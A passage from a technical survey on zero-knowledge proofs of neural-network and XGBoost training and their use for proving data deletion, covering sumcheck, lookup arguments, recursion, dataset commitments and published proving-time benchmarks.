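1. The value $\tilde C(2,3)$ is 100, so the lender has to show that the sum on the right is also 100.
2. The lender sends the polynomial inside the sum, $g(k) = (5+k)(8+2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k^2$.
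3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$.
4. It picks a random number, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 144$.
5. The lender reveals $\tilde A(2,4) = 9$ and $\tilde B(4,3) = 16$, with proofs that these values agree with its commitments. Their product is 144, and the verifier accepts.

For larger matrices, the lender and verifier repeat steps 2 to 4 once for each binary digit of $k$. In each round, the lender sends a quadratic polynomial in one digit, and a random number then replaces that digit. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices need 12 rounds. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* describes this as reducing a sum over all inputs to an evaluation at a single input.

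Now suppose the lender changes the last entry of $C$ to 51. Then $\tilde C(2,3)$ is 106, and the lender needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. The true $g$ won't do. Any other quadratic polynomial agrees with $g$ at no more than two points because, as Katz, in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, recalls, a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. The lender must hope that the verifier picks one of those two points. There is also a small chance that the random $u$ and $v$ hide the false entry. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the total probability of a false product passing is at most

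$$\frac{4\log_2 n}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field. With $n = 4{,}096$ and a field of about $2^{254}$ elements, this is around $2^{-248}$.

A smaller field makes the arithmetic faster but reduces the security margin. Abdolmaleki and colleagues support a 61-bit field and warn that it may not be secure enough for every use. In that field, the same product would have an error bound of about $2^{-55}$. In non-interactive proofs, the random numbers come from a hash of the earlier messages, so a cheating lender could try many false proofs in private until one worked. A well-equipped adversary may be able to make $2^{55}$ attempts. Systems with small fields can repeat the check or draw the random numbers from a larger field.

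The random choice of $u$ and $v$ is essential. In *zkLoRA*, a system for proving the fine-tuning of language models, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a sumcheck that also sums over the rows and columns of $C$. Taken literally, this compares only the total of all entries in $C$ with the total for $AB$, so the lender could add 1 to one entry, subtract 1 from another, and still pass.

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and writing them out as constraints adds a value to the witness for each one. With sumcheck, the lender computes the product $C$ once by ordinary means, and the extra work of proving it grows with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices, the proof takes on the order of $n^2$ operations instead of the $n^3$ that the constraints would take.

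In the fifth step of the exchange, the lender must open a commitment at a point such as (2, 4), which is not the position of any entry. A polynomial commitment allows this because it fixes a polynomial and lets the lender prove its value at any point. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between commitments made from elliptic-curve points and commitments that encode the data and hash it into a tree. The plain protocol is not zero-knowledge, since $g$ and the values 9 and 16 reveal combinations of the private entries. A lender that wants to protect its weights must hide these messages behind further commitments.

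### Checks that allow a tolerance

Sumcheck requires exact equality, so the lender has to train in whole numbers. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, replace each equality with a comparison within a small tolerance, so that both parties can use real numbers with ordinary rounding. A lender with a badly wrong result could then try to cheat by shrinking its error a little in each round until it fell within the tolerance, but Bitan and colleagues prove that a large error is unlikely to shrink that far. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the method from single sums to layered circuits. In their analysis, the precision that is sufficient grows in proportion to the number of layers, apart from a logarithmic factor. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests the method on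 a training run.

Such proofs could let the lender keep its usual training software, but they would bring back the tolerance that makes forging possible. The tolerance would have to be smaller than the error of any forgery the lender could find. Suliman and colleagues' measurements suggest this is feasible against the known attacks.

### Lookup tables for everything else

Between matrix products, a neural network applies functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The lender can prove that it computed these functions correctly with a lookup argument, in which it agrees with the verifier on a table of all correct input-output pairs and proves that every pair in its run is in the table.

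For inputs from −2 to 2, the table for ReLU is (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2). Once the lender has committed to its values, the verifier picks a random number $\alpha$ and turns each pair $(x, y)$ into the single number $x + \alpha y$. With $\alpha = 10$, the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22. Suppose the network applied ReLU to 2, −1 and 2. The lender's pairs become 22, −1 and 22, and it commits to the number of times it used each row: once for −1, twice for 22. The verifier then picks another random number $\beta$ and checks that

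$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_{j} \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j},$$

where the $s_i$ are the lender's values, the $t_j$ the table's and the $m_j$ the counts. Here both sides equal $\frac{1}{\beta - 1} + \frac{2}{\beta + 22}$. If the lender claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, its pair would become 9 and add the term $\frac{1}{\beta + 9}$ on the left, which no row of the table can match. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove this equation too. The range checks for rounding work in the same way, with a table of the numbers from 0 to 255.

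The proving work grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table, and a table for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion rows. For ReLU the lender can avoid it by splitting each input $z$ into an absolute value $z'$ and a sign bit $s$, the method of Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*:

$$z = z'(2s - 1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z's.$$

The lender must still show that $s$ is 0 or 1 and that $z'$ is in the allowed range, but it can prove the range digit by digit with small tables. For smooth functions such as the SwiGLU activation in the LLaMA language models, Liao and colleagues drop the last few digits of the input, prove that the remaining digits are correct, and look up the result in a table with 65,536 rows. This makes the function slightly less accurate, so the lender has to use the same coarse version in training.

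The softmax function needs a further device. It turns a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = e^{-x_i}, \qquad x_i = \ln\Big(\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - z_i.$$

Language models use it both to predict the next word and, in a part of each layer called attention, to decide how much weight each word gives to the others. The exponent $x_i$ can take so many values that one table for all of them would be impossibly large. But an exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the lender can split the exponent into digits. For $x = 2.345$,

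$$e^{-2.345} = e^{-2} \cdot e^{-0.345} \approx 0.1353 \times 0.7082 \approx 0.0958.$$

If an exponent has three digits before the decimal point and three after, two tables of 1,000 rows can replace one table of a million rows. Liao and colleagues split each exponent into five parts, each with 65,536 possible values. Their five tables have 327,680 rows in total, while a single table would need $2^{80}$ rows.

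The logarithm in the formula is the lender's private input. If the lender made it too large by 0.69, every output would be half its correct value, but every lookup would still succeed. The circuit therefore has to check that the outputs add up to 1. Liao and colleagues derive this identity but leave it out of the three checks they list for softmax. Since fixed-point outputs rarely add up to exactly 1, the check has to allow a tolerance, which leaves the lender a little freedom in choosing the logarithm.

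Normalization keeps the values in a layer at a steady size by dividing them by the square root of their variance. The lender can supply the root and have the circuit check it. For example, the circuit can confirm that the square root of 50 rounds down to 7 by checking that $7^2 \le 50 < 8^2$. This takes a few multiplications and range checks, which is much less work than computing the root.

### The backward pass and the optimizer

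A proof of an output stops at the last layer. In training, the lender must also work out how each weight contributed to the loss, which it does by going back through the layers in reverse order. Let a layer compute $Y = XW$ from the inputs $X$ and the weights $W$, and let $G_Y$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$. Then

$$G_W = X^{\top} G_Y, \qquad G_X = G_Y W^{\top}.$$

The training step uses $G_W$ to update the layer's weights and passes $G_X$ to the layer below, where it serves as that layer's $G_Y$. Each matrix product in the forward pass therefore requires two more in the backward pass.

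A proof of a training step contains everything in a proof of inference, plus the following:

- Stored activations. The formula for $G_W$ uses the layer's inputs from the forward pass, so the lender must keep them until the backward pass gets there and prove that it used the same values both times.
- Transposed matrices. Liao and colleagues prove each transposition with a lookup argument. With multilinear extensions it can be free, because $\widetilde{X^{\top}}(i,j) = \tilde X(j,i)$ and the verifier only has to swap two arguments.
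- Gradients of the nonlinear functions. For ReLU, the gradient passes through unchanged where the input was positive and becomes 0 elsewhere, so the circuit can reuse the sign bit: $G_z = s\,G_a$, where $G_a$ is the gradient with respect to ReLU's output. SwiGLU needs a second table for its derivative. For softmax, the gradient with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i\big(g_i - \sum_j p_j g_j\big)$, with $g_i$ the gradient with respect to $p_i$, which takes only additions and multiplications.
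- Optimizer state. The rule that turns gradients into new weights may depend on earlier gradients, and the lender has to commit to whatever it carries over.

When $z$ is exactly 0, which is common in whole-number arithmetic, both equations for ReLU hold whether the sign bit $s$ is 0 or 1, but the value of $s$ determines whether the gradient passes through. Requiring $z' - s$ to be non-negative would remove this ambiguity by forcing $s = 0$ whenever $z' = 0$.

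Plain gradient descent has no optimizer state: the update $W - \eta G_W$ takes one multiplication and one rounding per weight. Most large models use Adam or a variant called AdamW, which keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and another, $v$, of their squares:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

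This leaves out a correction for the first few steps and AdamW's extra term, which shrinks the weights slightly. The lender now has to commit to three numbers per weight instead of one, and each weight needs a square root and a division at every step.

The running averages can also retain traces of the deleted record. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, more than a third of a gradient's contribution to $v$ remains after 1,000 steps. A lender that retrains has to start with both averages at 0, and the circuit must enforce this. If an approximate method continues from the old weights, the agreed algorithm should specify what happens to the old averages.

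LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The gradients are $G_{W'}A^{\top}$ for $B$ and $B^{\top}G_{W'}$ for $A$, where $W' = W + BA$. The lender needs no gradients or optimizer state for the frozen weights and can reuse one commitment to them at every step. But it must still prove the forward pass through the frozen layers and the backward pass that carries the gradient through them.

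The circuit also has to connect the layers, or the lender could prove that each was computed correctly but on unrelated inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses copy constraints, which require the output of one operation to equal the input of the next. It applies them only to a forward pass, to avoid the backward pass and optimizer update that each training step would add. An alternative, the GKR protocol (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum), starts with a claim about the output and uses sumcheck to reduce it to a claim about the layer below, repeating this until it reaches the input.

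### From one step to a whole run

At the end of step $t$, the lender publishes a commitment $c_t$ to the weights and the optimizer state. The proof for the next step shows that training on a batch turns the values committed in $c_t$ into those committed in $c_{t+1}$. Each proof starts from the commitment that the previous one ended with, so the lender cannot switch models between steps. The customer still has to check one proof per step.

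Recursion replaces these proofs with a single one. Checking a proof is a computation, so the lender can write the check as a circuit and prove that it performed the check. The proof for step $t$ then shows both that the step is correct and that the lender holds a valid proof for all the steps before it. Checking the last proof therefore verifies the whole run. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built their system Kaizen this way in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Its proof size and verification time do not depend on the number of steps, and the lender does not have to decide in advance when to stop training.

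The lender's work still grows with every step, and each step now includes verifying an earlier proof inside the circuit. Opening polynomial commitments takes a lot of the computation in that verification, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues combine the openings from different steps. Li and Fan (2025) use a tree of hashes to fold together the proofs for the steps of a recurrent network, which reads its input one element at a time. A recursive proof can hide the network's architecture as well as the run's length. The circuit would normally make the architecture public, but in Cong, Chow and colleagues' *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (2025), a final proof shows that the earlier ones are valid without revealing it.

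Sun and colleagues shorten the proof without recursion. All layers and steps repeat the same few operations, and once the lender has committed to the values on both sides of each ReLU, it can prove the operations in any order. It therefore stacks $N$ matrix products of the same shape into one three-dimensional array and proves them together. The extra index adds $\log_2 N$ rounds to the sumcheck, so 1,000 products need about ten more rounds than one. However, the lender must commit to all the stacked values before it can begin the proof, whereas recursion lets it finish one step and move on.

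With either method, the final statement has to include the number of steps and the commitment to the initial weights. Otherwise the lender could stop early or start from weights that already reflected the deleted record. Abdolmaleki and colleagues carry this commitment through the recursion. Their printed protocol makes the weights before each step public, so a lender would have to replace those weights with commitments to keep its model secret.

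### Tying each batch to the dataset

So far, a step's proof shows that the weights changed correctly for some batch. The batch is part of the witness, and the proof doesn't establish where its records came from. In the earlier toy model, which moves halfway towards each record, the values were 4, 8 and 2. Suppose the lender deletes the 8 and commits to a dataset that contains only 4 and 2, but then trains on 4, 8 and 2 as before and gets 3.5. Each step is a correct update for the record in its batch, so every proof verifies. The proof that the committed dataset doesn't contain the 8 is also valid, even though the 8 has shaped the model just as it did before. The protocol that Liao and colleagues print has this gap because it draws each batch from the training data but shows no commitment to the dataset. On its own, it could not support a proof of unlearning.

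A Merkle tree closes the gap. The lender hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. For four records, with $h_a$ to $h_d$ as their hashes,

$$\rho = \mathrm{Hash}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(h_a, h_b),\, \mathrm{Hash}(h_c, h_d)\big).$$

To prove that $c$ is in the dataset, the lender supplies $h_d$ and $\mathrm{Hash}(h_a, h_b)$, and the circuit recomputes the root from these hashes and $c$. With 100,000 records, the path from a record to the root has 17 hashes, so a batch of 50 takes 850 hashes in addition to those for the records. In *VeriDP*, every record in every batch comes with such a path, and the circuit uses the same record to compute the gradient. The recursion carries the root from step to step, so the lender cannot change the dataset during training.

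The tree also makes deletion easy to prove. The lender replaces $h_b$ with a fixed value that means "empty", and a single path shows that the old and new trees differ only at that leaf. The circuit for a training step must then reject empty leaves.

Proving that each record is permitted does not stop the lender from choosing convenient batches. To prevent this, the circuit has to compute each record's position from a random value that the lender cannot influence, as *zkUnlearner* does with its verifiable random function. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive a seed for each step from the dataset's root, the step number and the lender's secret random value, but their circuit uses the seed to generate noise, not to select records. A lender could also try many secret values before committing to one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest adding public randomness from an outside source to reduce this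 risk.

### What makes a proof grow

A proof covers every intermediate value in a training step, and these far outnumber the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, while the weights would fit into 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The prover can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU because it processes the layers one at a time.

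The work grows differently for different kinds of values. Sequence length here means the number of tokens, or word fragments, in each training text.

| Part of the proof | Parameters | Sequence length | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to frozen weights | In proportion | No effect | No effect | Once per run |
| Opening those commitments | In proportion | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Every step |
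| Weight gradients, updates and optimizer state | In proportion to trainable weights | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Every step |
| Activations and their gradients | With the width and number of layers | In proportion | In proportion | Every step |
| Softmax in attention | With the number of layers and attention heads | With the square | In proportion | Every step |
| Paths to the dataset's root | No effect | No effect, apart from hashing longer records | In proportion | Every step |
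| Verifying the previous proof inside the circuit (with recursion) | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly | Every step |

Xia and colleagues compared the work that fixed weights and intermediate values require in proofs of LoRA fine-tuning. As they raised the sequence length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time to open the commitments to the weights stayed nearly constant, while the work for intermediate values grew. A lender would therefore gain most from faster openings when texts are short, and from more efficient handling of activations and lookups when they are long.

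Attention lookups grow fastest as texts get longer because attention compares every token with every other. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads computes about 4.2 million softmax entries for a text of 64 tokens, and about 4.3 billion for one of 2,048. Each entry takes five lookups, so the longer text needs more than 21 billion in the forward pass alone. Splitting long texts into shorter ones would reduce the lookups, but the model could not learn connections between distant parts of a text.

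## Proving times and model sizes reached so far

A model owner who deletes records by retraining has to prove a whole training run each time. Published proving times give only a rough idea of how long this would take, because they measure very different workloads. Some researchers have proved a complete run on hundreds of thousands of records, but the best-known result for models with billions of parameters covers one training step on one text.

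### Early proofs of training

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined proofs of training and tested them on logistic regression, using 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. An ordinary SNARK would have taken too long, so they combined SNARKs with MPC-in-the-head. The prover splits its data into random-looking shares, simulates several parties who compute on the shares together, and commits to everything each party sees. The verifier picks some of the parties and checks their work. Those parties hold too few shares to reveal the data.

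The prover needed about an hour for the part of the proof that depends only on the data, and less than ten minutes for the part that also depends on the model. The verifier's main check took under half a minute. The prover processed roughly 60,000 data values per second, compared with about four in Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiments, although the hardware and training settings differed. The proof is almost 350 megabytes, nearly two million times the size of a Groth16 proof. A lender could reuse the data-only part for several models trained on the same data. A deletion changes the data, so the lender would probably have to repeat at least some of that part.

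Sun and colleagues' zkDL extended proofs of training to networks with millions of weights. It stacks the operations from many layers and training steps and proves them together. A GPU proved one training step in less than a second for a network with eight fully connected layers and 10 million weights, trained in batches of 64.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with about 10 million weights, whereas the original has about 133 million. With batches of 16 images, each training step took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs. A single proof covers the entire run, takes up 1.63 megabytes and can be checked in 0.13 seconds. Three passes over 1,000 training images would require 188 steps, which would take about 47 hours to prove.

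Kaizen takes 56 seconds per image, while zkDL takes less than a sixtieth of a second per example for a network with the same number of weights. Part of the gap comes from VGG-11's convolutions. If the images are 32 by 32 pixels, one forward pass takes about 150 million multiplications, or 15 per weight, while a fully connected network uses each weight once. Kaizen also has to verify the previous proof inside each new one, and zkDL's stacking uses a GPU efficiently.

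The same count of multiplications gives a rough estimate of Kaizen's overhead. The forward and backward passes for 16 images take about 7 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in around a tenth of a second. Proving a step would then take about 10,000 times as long as running it without a proof.

In *Confidential-DPproof* (2024), Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues proved complete runs of differentially private training. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, to 91% accuracy in about 100 hours, including the proof. The privacy guarantee was strict, with a parameter $\varepsilon$ of 0.55 (lower values mean that the model can reveal less about any one record). Accuracy this high under such a strict guarantee usually requires a network pretrained on other data, so the proof probably covered only a small classifier on top of such a network.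 In *VeriDP* (2026), Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved the same kind of training for models with up to 11.2 million weights, so model sizes in this line of research have stayed close to the size that Kaizen reached.

### Gradient-boosted trees

A lender might use XGBoost instead of a neural network, as many companies do for tables of customer data. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) presented the first proof of training for XGBoost and tested it on three datasets, including one on credit defaults.

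Suppose four customers have borrowed money. Two repaid, which XGBoost records as $y = 0$, and two defaulted, recorded as $y = 1$. The program starts by giving everyone the average default probability, $p = 0.5$. It then computes $g = p - y$ and $h = p(1-p)$ for each customer, which gives $g = 0.5$ for those who repaid, $g = -0.5$ for those who defaulted, and $h = 0.25$ for all four. To choose a question for the tree, it compares the gain from every possible split into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$:

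$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda} - \frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right) - \gamma$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are the sums of $g$ and $h$ within a group, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are settings that discourage complicated trees. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the gain is about 0.67 if the number of late payments separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, and 0 if home ownership puts one of each in both groups. XGBoost therefore splits on late payments. Each final group, or leaf, gets the weight $G/(H+\lambda)$, which is 0.67 on one side and −0.67 on the other. With a learning rate of 0.3, the predicted default probabilities become 45% and 55%.

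Repeating this procedure inside a proof would take a lot of work, because the prover would have to sort the customers into groups at every node without revealing who went where. Melissaris and colleagues instead check the finished trees. The prover runs every customer through each tree to find the leaf they reach, then adds up $g$ and $h$ from the leaves back to the root. The proof shows that each split has the largest possible gain and that each leaf has the right weight. Melissaris and colleagues prove that this check accepts a model if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it. Once the prover has computed the predictions after each tree, it can check all the trees in parallel.

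XGBoost removes splits with no positive gain, so a tree's shape could reveal something about the data. ZKBoost fills the gaps with dummy nodes so that every tree looks complete from outside. It also uses range checks to prevent a form of cheating that could affect other systems for proving machine learning. Arithmetic in a proof system wraps around at a fixed number, so without range checks on intermediate values, a dishonest lender could choose ones that overflow and make a false result look right.

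ZKBoost uses whole-number arithmetic, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost. To compare speeds, Melissaris and colleagues adapted their method to random forests, which are collections of independently trained trees, and found it 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, an earlier system. XGBoost's trees depend on one another, so this comparison doesn't show how long the method takes on XGBoost. ZKBoost also omits some features of commercial versions, such as special handling of missing values.

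The dataset is committed, so ZKBoost could support a proof of unlearning by retraining. However, the lender and the verifier have to run the protocol together, using vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE). The verifier holds secret random values, so the proof convinces only that verifier. A lender with many customers would need an auditor they all trusted.

### One LoRA step on a language model

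*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of zkLoRA, reports proofs of a LoRA step for each of six language models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered a batch of one text and ran on one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving took from 122 seconds for LLaMA-3.2 3B to 249 seconds for OPT 13B, and verification took from 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Creating the polynomial commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, bringing the total for OPT 13B to more than 13 minutes.

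Liao and colleagues also ran the training step without a proof, which took 0.89 seconds for LLaMA-3.2 3B. The overhead is therefore

$$\frac{121.93}{0.89} \approx 137 \quad\text{without commitments,}\qquad \frac{121.93 + 156}{0.89} \approx 312 \quad\text{with them.}$$

LLaMA-2 7B took 1.12 seconds without a proof, and the overhead with commitments is a factor of between 316 and 430. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, but they measured between two and three.

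With larger batches, the overhead would probably be higher. The plain step took 0.47 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.25 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one, so much of the time seems to be a fixed delay that depends little on model size. A GPU can process several texts together in little more time than one, but the proof must cover each text's activations separately, so it gains less from batching.

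Whether the lender would have to create the commitments at every step depends on what they contain. Liao and colleagues say in the published version that the commitments cover the model's weights, but in the preprint that they cover the intermediate computations, which change at every step. The size of the commitments supports the published version. In Hyrax, the scheme that zkLoRA uses, committing to a matrix with $N$ entries takes about $\sqrt{N}$ points on an elliptic curve, or about 1.2 to 1.3 million points for the weights of LLaMA-2 7B. If each point takes 144 bytes, as in a format common in GPU software, the total is between 170 and 190 megabytes. Liao and colleagues measured 183 megabytes. If the commitments do cover the weights, the lender could commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitments at every step, which would bring the overhead for a long run on the 3-billion-parameter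 model close to 137.

Neither version gives the length of the text or the rank of the LoRA matrices. The softmax work grows with the square of the text length, so readers need that length to convert 249 seconds into a proving time for a real fine-tuning dataset.

The printed protocol does not tie the text to a committed dataset, and it includes no proof for the normalization layers or for the loss from which the backward pass starts. If the implementation also left out the proof for the loss, the lender could start the backward pass with any gradient it chose, regardless of the text.

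The printed gradient formula is also incomplete. Each layer adds its input $R$ to the result of its computation $F(R)$, so the derivative of its output is $1 + F'(R)$, but the formula omits the 1. A circuit that implemented the formula as printed would prove the execution of a different training rule from standard LoRA.

Liao and colleagues do not describe a way to combine the proofs from different steps, so the proofs accumulate as training goes on. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3.2 3B on 10,000 texts like the one in the experiment, one per step, would take the lender about two and a half hours without proofs. Proving every step on the same GPU would take two weeks, and the customer would need more than five hours to verify all 10,000 proofs.

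### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would solve several of these problems. The model owner puts its training data in a Merkle tree and proves that every batch comes from it. The proofs cover the AdamW optimizer, and recursion combines the proofs of all steps into one. The paper reports a proving time of 16.8 seconds per step on a server with two to four GPUs, with LoRA matrices of rank 8, batches of 64 and texts of 2,048 tokens. Hiding which records are in each batch adds 1.1 seconds. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds.

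Akgül and colleagues present these figures as measurements averaged over three runs, but they don't identify the language model, training data or proof software, or give the model's size. They say they publish their build files but don't say where. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the experiment or tell whether the model has 100 million parameters or 10 billion.

The reported number of steps per pass is also hard to reconcile with the dataset size. The main dataset has 200,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the results refer to passes of 10,000 steps.

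A bigger problem is that doubling the rank from 8 to 16 raised the proving time from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, an increase of 86%. The rank determines only the size of the small added matrices, and for a frozen matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the higher rank adds only about 0.4% to the total number of parameters. The proof should also cover the passes through the frozen layers, which hardly change with the rank. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, updating the added matrices accounted for at most about 0.2 seconds of proving time. If the timings of Akgül and colleagues are genuine, their proof probably leaves out most of the computation in the frozen model. Their formula for the circuit size also suggests this, since it counts the trainable parameters and the attention computation but not the products with frozen matrices.

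The proof also allows each new weight to differ from the correct value by a tolerance that includes the error in the softmax approximation, which is 0.003 by default. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per step, and LoRA learning rates are usually a few ten-thousandths. Taken literally, this tolerance is several times larger than the update, so a lender could leave all its weights unchanged and still prove that it had carried out the step.

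The design is a useful outline of what a proof of fine-tuning should include. But the 16.8-second figure is weak evidence of how fast such proofs can be until someone names the model and reproduces the timings.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Model | Computation timed | Proving time | Verification time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg, Goel and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | Training on 262,144 records | About 1 h for the data, under 10 min for the model | Under 30 s for the main check | Under 350 MB |
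| zkDL | Fully connected network, 10 million weights | One step, batch of 64 | Under 1 s | — | — |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | One step, batch of 16 | 15 min | 0.13 s for the whole run | 1.63 MB for the whole run |
| Confidential-DPproof | Image classifier | Complete run on CIFAR-10 | About 100 h, including training | Verifier takes part throughout | — |
| zkLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters, mostly frozen | One step, one text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 1.9–3.7 s per step | Commitments of 136–233 MB |
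| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues | Unnamed language model | One step, batch of 64 | 16.8 s | 0.18 s for the whole run | 4.1 MB for the whole run |
| ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues | XGBoost trees | Complete run | 3–6 times faster than Sparrow on random forests | Verifier takes part throughout | — |

Parameter counts greatly exaggerate the progress in proofs of training. They grew from 10 million weights to 13 billion in about two years, but zkLoRA trains only a tiny fraction of those weights. Liao and colleagues add LoRA matrices to just one weight matrix in each layer. If their rank was 8, LLaMA-2 7B had about 2.1 million trainable numbers, or 0.03% of the total. That is fewer than in the networks that Sun and colleagues and Abbaszadeh and colleagues trained in full. Liao and colleagues also use plain gradient descent, so they don't have to prove the running averages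 that AdamW keeps for each trainable weight.

Proving time depends more on the number of intermediate values than on the number of weights, frozen or trained. OPT 13B has about four times as many parameters as LLaMA-3.2 3B, but its proof took only twice as long. The number of layers times their width roughly determines the number of intermediate values per token. This product is 2.4 times as large for OPT 13B, which is much closer to the difference in proving time.

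A parameter count can also include weights that the computation didn't use. LLaMA-3.2 11B is a vision model, but Liao and colleagues trained it on English text, so the weights that process images were probably unused.

The amount of training matters as much as the size of the model. Garg, Goel and colleagues proved the training of a model with only about a thousand weights, but on more than a quarter of a million records. A customer could use that proof to establish how the entire model was trained. The proof for OPT 13B covers one small change to an existing model, and its headline time is 249 seconds, or 803 seconds including the commitments.

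### Proving a deletion

Nobody has reported using any of these seven systems to prove a deletion. Among the systems covered so far, the measured proofs of unlearning come from Eisenhofer and colleagues, who deleted 10 of 100 records from a linear regression, and from *zkUnlearner*, which timed single masked training steps on models of at most about 40 weights.

Several of the larger systems could be adapted to prove unlearning. Kaizen, ZKBoost and the method of Garg, Goel and colleagues already prove training on a committed dataset, so they could be used to prove retraining if combined with a proof that the old and new datasets differ only by the deleted record. zkLoRA would first need a commitment to the training data and a proof that each batch came from it.

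Akgül and colleagues outline a proof of unlearning but report no test of it. The owner would repeat the steps that used the deleted record, this time without it. To match retraining, however, the owner would have to redo every step from the first affected one onwards. In a run of 3,125 steps with one pass through the data, a record appears halfway through on average. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving the second half again would take more than seven hours. If ten customers asked for deletion together, the earliest of their records would appear on average one-eleventh of the way through the run, so the owner would have to prove about 91% of it again.

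## Unlearning methods designed to be cheap to prove

A model owner can avoid proving thousands of training steps by choosing an unlearning update that involves no training. If a few linear equations determine the new weights, the prover can solve them with any software, and the circuit only has to check the solution. But the parties have to accept an approximate method designed partly to be easy to prove.

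### Checking a solution instead of computing it

Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, in *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, explain the principle with a division. Suppose a circuit needs $r = 30/x$. It could compute the inverse of $x$ as $x^{p-2}$, where $p$ is the prime that defines the field, but for a 254-bit prime this takes more than 250 multiplications. Alternatively, the prover supplies $r$ as part of the witness and the circuit checks that

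$$r \cdot x = 30,$$

which takes one constraint. If $x$ is 0, no value of $r$ passes.

The savings are much larger for optimization problems. A solver repeats its steps until it can't improve the answer, and a circuit must contain as many repetitions as any input might need. With an existing compiler, a linear program with three variables and three equations needed over a million multiplications. But many such problems have a certificate of optimality, a short list of conditions that only an optimal solution meets. Angel and colleagues built a compiler called Otti that turns optimization problems into checks of these certificates. Spartan then proved the solutions to their benchmark problems in 0.1 to 19 seconds. For linear programs and the related semidefinite programs, proving took 30 to 40 times as long as solving, on average. ZKBoost applies the same principle by checking finished trees.

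Neural network training generally has no such certificate, because the owner usually stops before the weights reach an optimum, and many different weights may have a gradient of zero. Otti handles some cases of stochastic gradient descent using certificates with a small probability of error, but these certificates depend on training converging quickly. An unlearning method that takes little compute to prove therefore needs an update that is a simple optimization problem with a single solution.

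### Zeroing weights on other people's devices

*Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi, 2025) proposed an update of this kind for models that run on personal devices. A provider sends every device the same model, and each owner fine-tunes it on private data. When the provider has to delete some of its original training data, it wants proof that every device has removed that data too.

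The lender would be in this position if it supplied its scoring model to independent brokers and each broker fine-tuned it on its own clients' files. When the former customer asks for deletion, a broker becomes the prover and the lender becomes the verifier. The broker won't show the lender its weights or its clients' data, and the lender doesn't want to send the brokers the record it is supposed to delete.

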